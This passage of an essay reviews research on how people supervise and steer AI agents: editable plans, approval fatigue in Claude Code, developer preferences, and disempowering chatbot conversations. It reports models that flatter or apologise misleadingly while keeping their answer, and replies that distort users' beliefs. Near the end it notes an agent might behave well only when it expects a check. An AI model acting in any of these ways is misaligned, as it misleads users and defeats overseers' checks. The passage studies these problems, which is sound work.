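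The currency task shows why a readable plan may still mislead people. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped the second. To prevent this, participants had to remember from the tutorial that each action needed its own step.

Participants who could not edit the plans said they trusted the flawed ones 79 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the task and group. Those who could edit the plans were no better at judging them. About a third of the tasks with a sound plan still ended in a wrong result. People who took part in planning or execution also found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

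Participants could not change the plan once the agent had started, though one wanted to "plan, test, observe, back to planning". *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets scientists alternate between planning and running steps. The agent writes its plan inside the scientist's own project document, and the scientist can edit the steps or take on some of them. The scientist can also run one step and correct its output before the agent continues, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list that the agent will summarize.

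Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, to work on questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa. In Cocoa, they spent 15 percent of their time correcting or taking over the agent's work, compared with 3 percent in the chat, and they spent less time passively reading output. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and no participant rated the chat higher. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly.

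Cocoa therefore gave people more control without making the tool noticeably harder to use, but nobody independently judged whether their research improved. A person who deletes a paper they think is irrelevant changes what the agent does next, but the summary improves only if they are right about the paper.

### How people supervise agents at work

Evidence from daily use comes mainly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when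 the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, where more can go wrong in each turn. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. The records don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

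On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and in only 5 percent of interruptions did they change what they wanted. Claude classified these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

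Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company has since made a more automatic mode the default on several plans, and it reports that this mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more automatic mode, since the agent gets more done when it stops less often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rate alone can't establish this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent of requests if 99 percent were harmless. Testing the explanation requires data on how often users approved harmful requests.

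*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence of inattention. It surveyed 203 developers about how closely they checked the code that agents wrote and the actions agents took while writing it. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This is risky because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check.

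### Why fewer approvals need not mean less steering

One task in the Magentic-UI study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In one session, the agent assumed the user didn't live in Washington State. Every click that followed was harmless, so the user could have approved all of them and still got the wrong prices. The user would have changed the answer by telling the agent once where they lived.

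An instruction given once can shape every later step, as a constraint can in MAPGEN. A user who gives good instructions may therefore steer the agent more than one who approves every click, even if the first user approves nothing.

Frequent approval requests also leave people less time to consider each one. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents built on its models were irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. A person who spends five seconds on each of 1,000 requests uses 83 minutes. If the agent asked only about the eight irreversible actions, the person could spend ten minutes on each in about the same time.

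This works only if the agent recognizes which actions people can't undo. Even reading a file can lead to irreversible harm if the file contains a password and the agent sends it to someone. Users also need to see what the agent is doing so they can interrupt its mistakes. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses cited limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of its work, or a way to reverse it.

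### Work that people want to keep

People also limit agents for reasons other than the risk of mistakes. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analyzed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI in their work. In 74 percent of the responses, developers wanted AI to act only with their approval, only make suggestions, or stay out. In 10 percent, they would let it decide unless they objected, and in 16 percent they would let it work alone.

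Developers accepted the most AI autonomy in testing and security checks, and the least in design, communication and mentoring. One developer described mentoring as "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology". Developers would give AI less autonomy over tasks they identified with more strongly. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even subject to their approval. On code review, one explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

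*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, describes a similar pattern as "bounded delegation". Developers wanted AI to take over tedious work but leave the craft and judgment to them, however capable the model was. These preferences are about how to spend a working life, so an agent's accuracy can't prove them wrong. An employer may still overrule them if the agent is cheaper. Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy from it, so the preferences can also change.

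### Conversations in which people hand over their judgment

Some people do the opposite and hand over decisions that depend on their own values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- The person could come to believe something false about the world.
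- They could let the AI make a moral or personal judgment for them.
- They could let it decide or carry out an action that ought to reflect their values.

In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or press them to put the economy ahead of the forest. Or the person might value the forest but submit a public comment, written by the AI, that doesn't express their position.

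The researchers rated the potential for harm because they usually could not see what people believed or did afterward. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though rates were much higher on topics such as relationships. At the overall rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of severe cases daily.

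In some conversations, users asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word, across 50 to 100 exchanges. The AI also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some people later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Only a small, self-selected group of users submits ratings, usually before they know how things turned out. But developers use such ratings in training, where they can also favor a finished answer over a useful question. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

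More controls would not have helped most of these users, who could have rewritten every message and chose not to. Before drafting a message, an advisor could instead ask users what they want to tell their partner. Some would find this irritating, and people who struggle with words may reasonably want a draft. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, but argue that it becomes harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their values.

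### When the user disagrees

An advisor that takes guidance also has to respond to people who say it is wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 language models respond to such challenges. The models answered 210 questions that asked for facts, explanations or advice. A simulated user then challenged each answer with a remark such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this." Another language model classified the 32,340 replies.

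The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent, and replaced it with a different claim in under 2 percent. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent.

The models' comments on the disagreement were a poor guide to whether they had changed their answer. They apologized, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side in 85 percent of replies. About one reply in five contained an explicit apology but kept the original claim. A user who reads "I apologize" may think that their correction has taken effect when the agent is still working from that claim. In a system with an editable plan, the user could check the plan to see whether the correction was made.

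The challenges contained no new evidence, so they gave the models little reason to change a factual answer. But some of the original answers may have been wrong, so keeping a claim isn't always right, and the headline figures don't separate these cases. The models responded differently to challenges about advice. They referred the user to an outside authority, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 28 percent of these replies, and in 57 percent when the advice was about health. A referral can be sensible, but it doesn't help someone who objects that the advice ignored their priorities.

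A useful follow-up would test how the same model responds to objections about facts and objections about goals. For example, a user might deny a correct figure in a savings plan, or explain that they would rather retire early than leave an inheritance. A good advisor would keep the figure unless the user had evidence against it, but would rewrite the plan around early retirement. A single score for how often models give way would count abandoning the correct figure and rewriting the plan as the same behavior.

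### What to steer when the agent is better

One view is that people should defer to an agent on most of the decisions it helps with if it is better than they are at most of them and is trustworthy, meaning reliable on the kind of question at hand, honest about its uncertainty and faithful to their goals. The larger the agent's advantage, the more mistakes people make by deciding alone. People already defer to surgeons and pharmacists, which gives them more time for things they care about more. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. For example, a sailor with GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

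It is hard to verify that an agent is trustworthy and remains so. Random checks can help. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. But if one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, 300 checks have a 97 percent chance of missing every catastrophic decision. Checks also need experts who can recognize mistakes, and fewer people will learn how if everyone defers to the agent. An agent with goals of its own might also behave well whenever it expects a check.

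Deference that is sensible for each person could still harm society as a whole. If millions of people rely on the same model, they will all make its mistakes at once. Sharma and colleagues cite an argument by Kulveit and others that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and culture as AI outcompetes them.

The alternative is an advisor that strengthens people's own reasoning. Like Miller's evaluative AI, it would present evidence and leave the decision to the user, but it would also raise objections and help users work out what they want. This preserves the skills that oversight depends on. It also suits questions about values, which Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover for themselves. They think an AI that replaces the user's values with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it is meant to help.

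This approach still reduces accuracy when the agent is much better than the person, and it takes effort that many people don't want to make. An advisor that can improve someone's reasoning can also steer it by choosing which evidence to put first and which objections to leave out. People could feel they are thinking more carefully while moving steadily toward the AI's opinion.

The case for deferring to an AI agent is stronger on questions of fact and method, where experts can measure its record. No such record exists for questions about ends, so there the case for strengthening people's own reasoning is stronger. If an AI predicts bridge failures better than any engineer, a county should generally accept its judgment about which bridges are weakest and send inspectors to a random sample. The county should still decide whether ambulances matter more than traffic. To help with that decision,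 the advisor should show who gains and loses under each choice, and a second advisor could look for options the first left out.

People should also keep control over which actions always need their approval, who checks the agent's record and when to stop relying on the agent. Demolishing a bridge should require a person's consent even if the agent is nearly always right, because demolition can't be reversed. A county that relies on an agent to inspect its bridges should keep training some engineers to inspect them, even while the agent does it better, because without those engineers the county couldn't stop relying on the agent.
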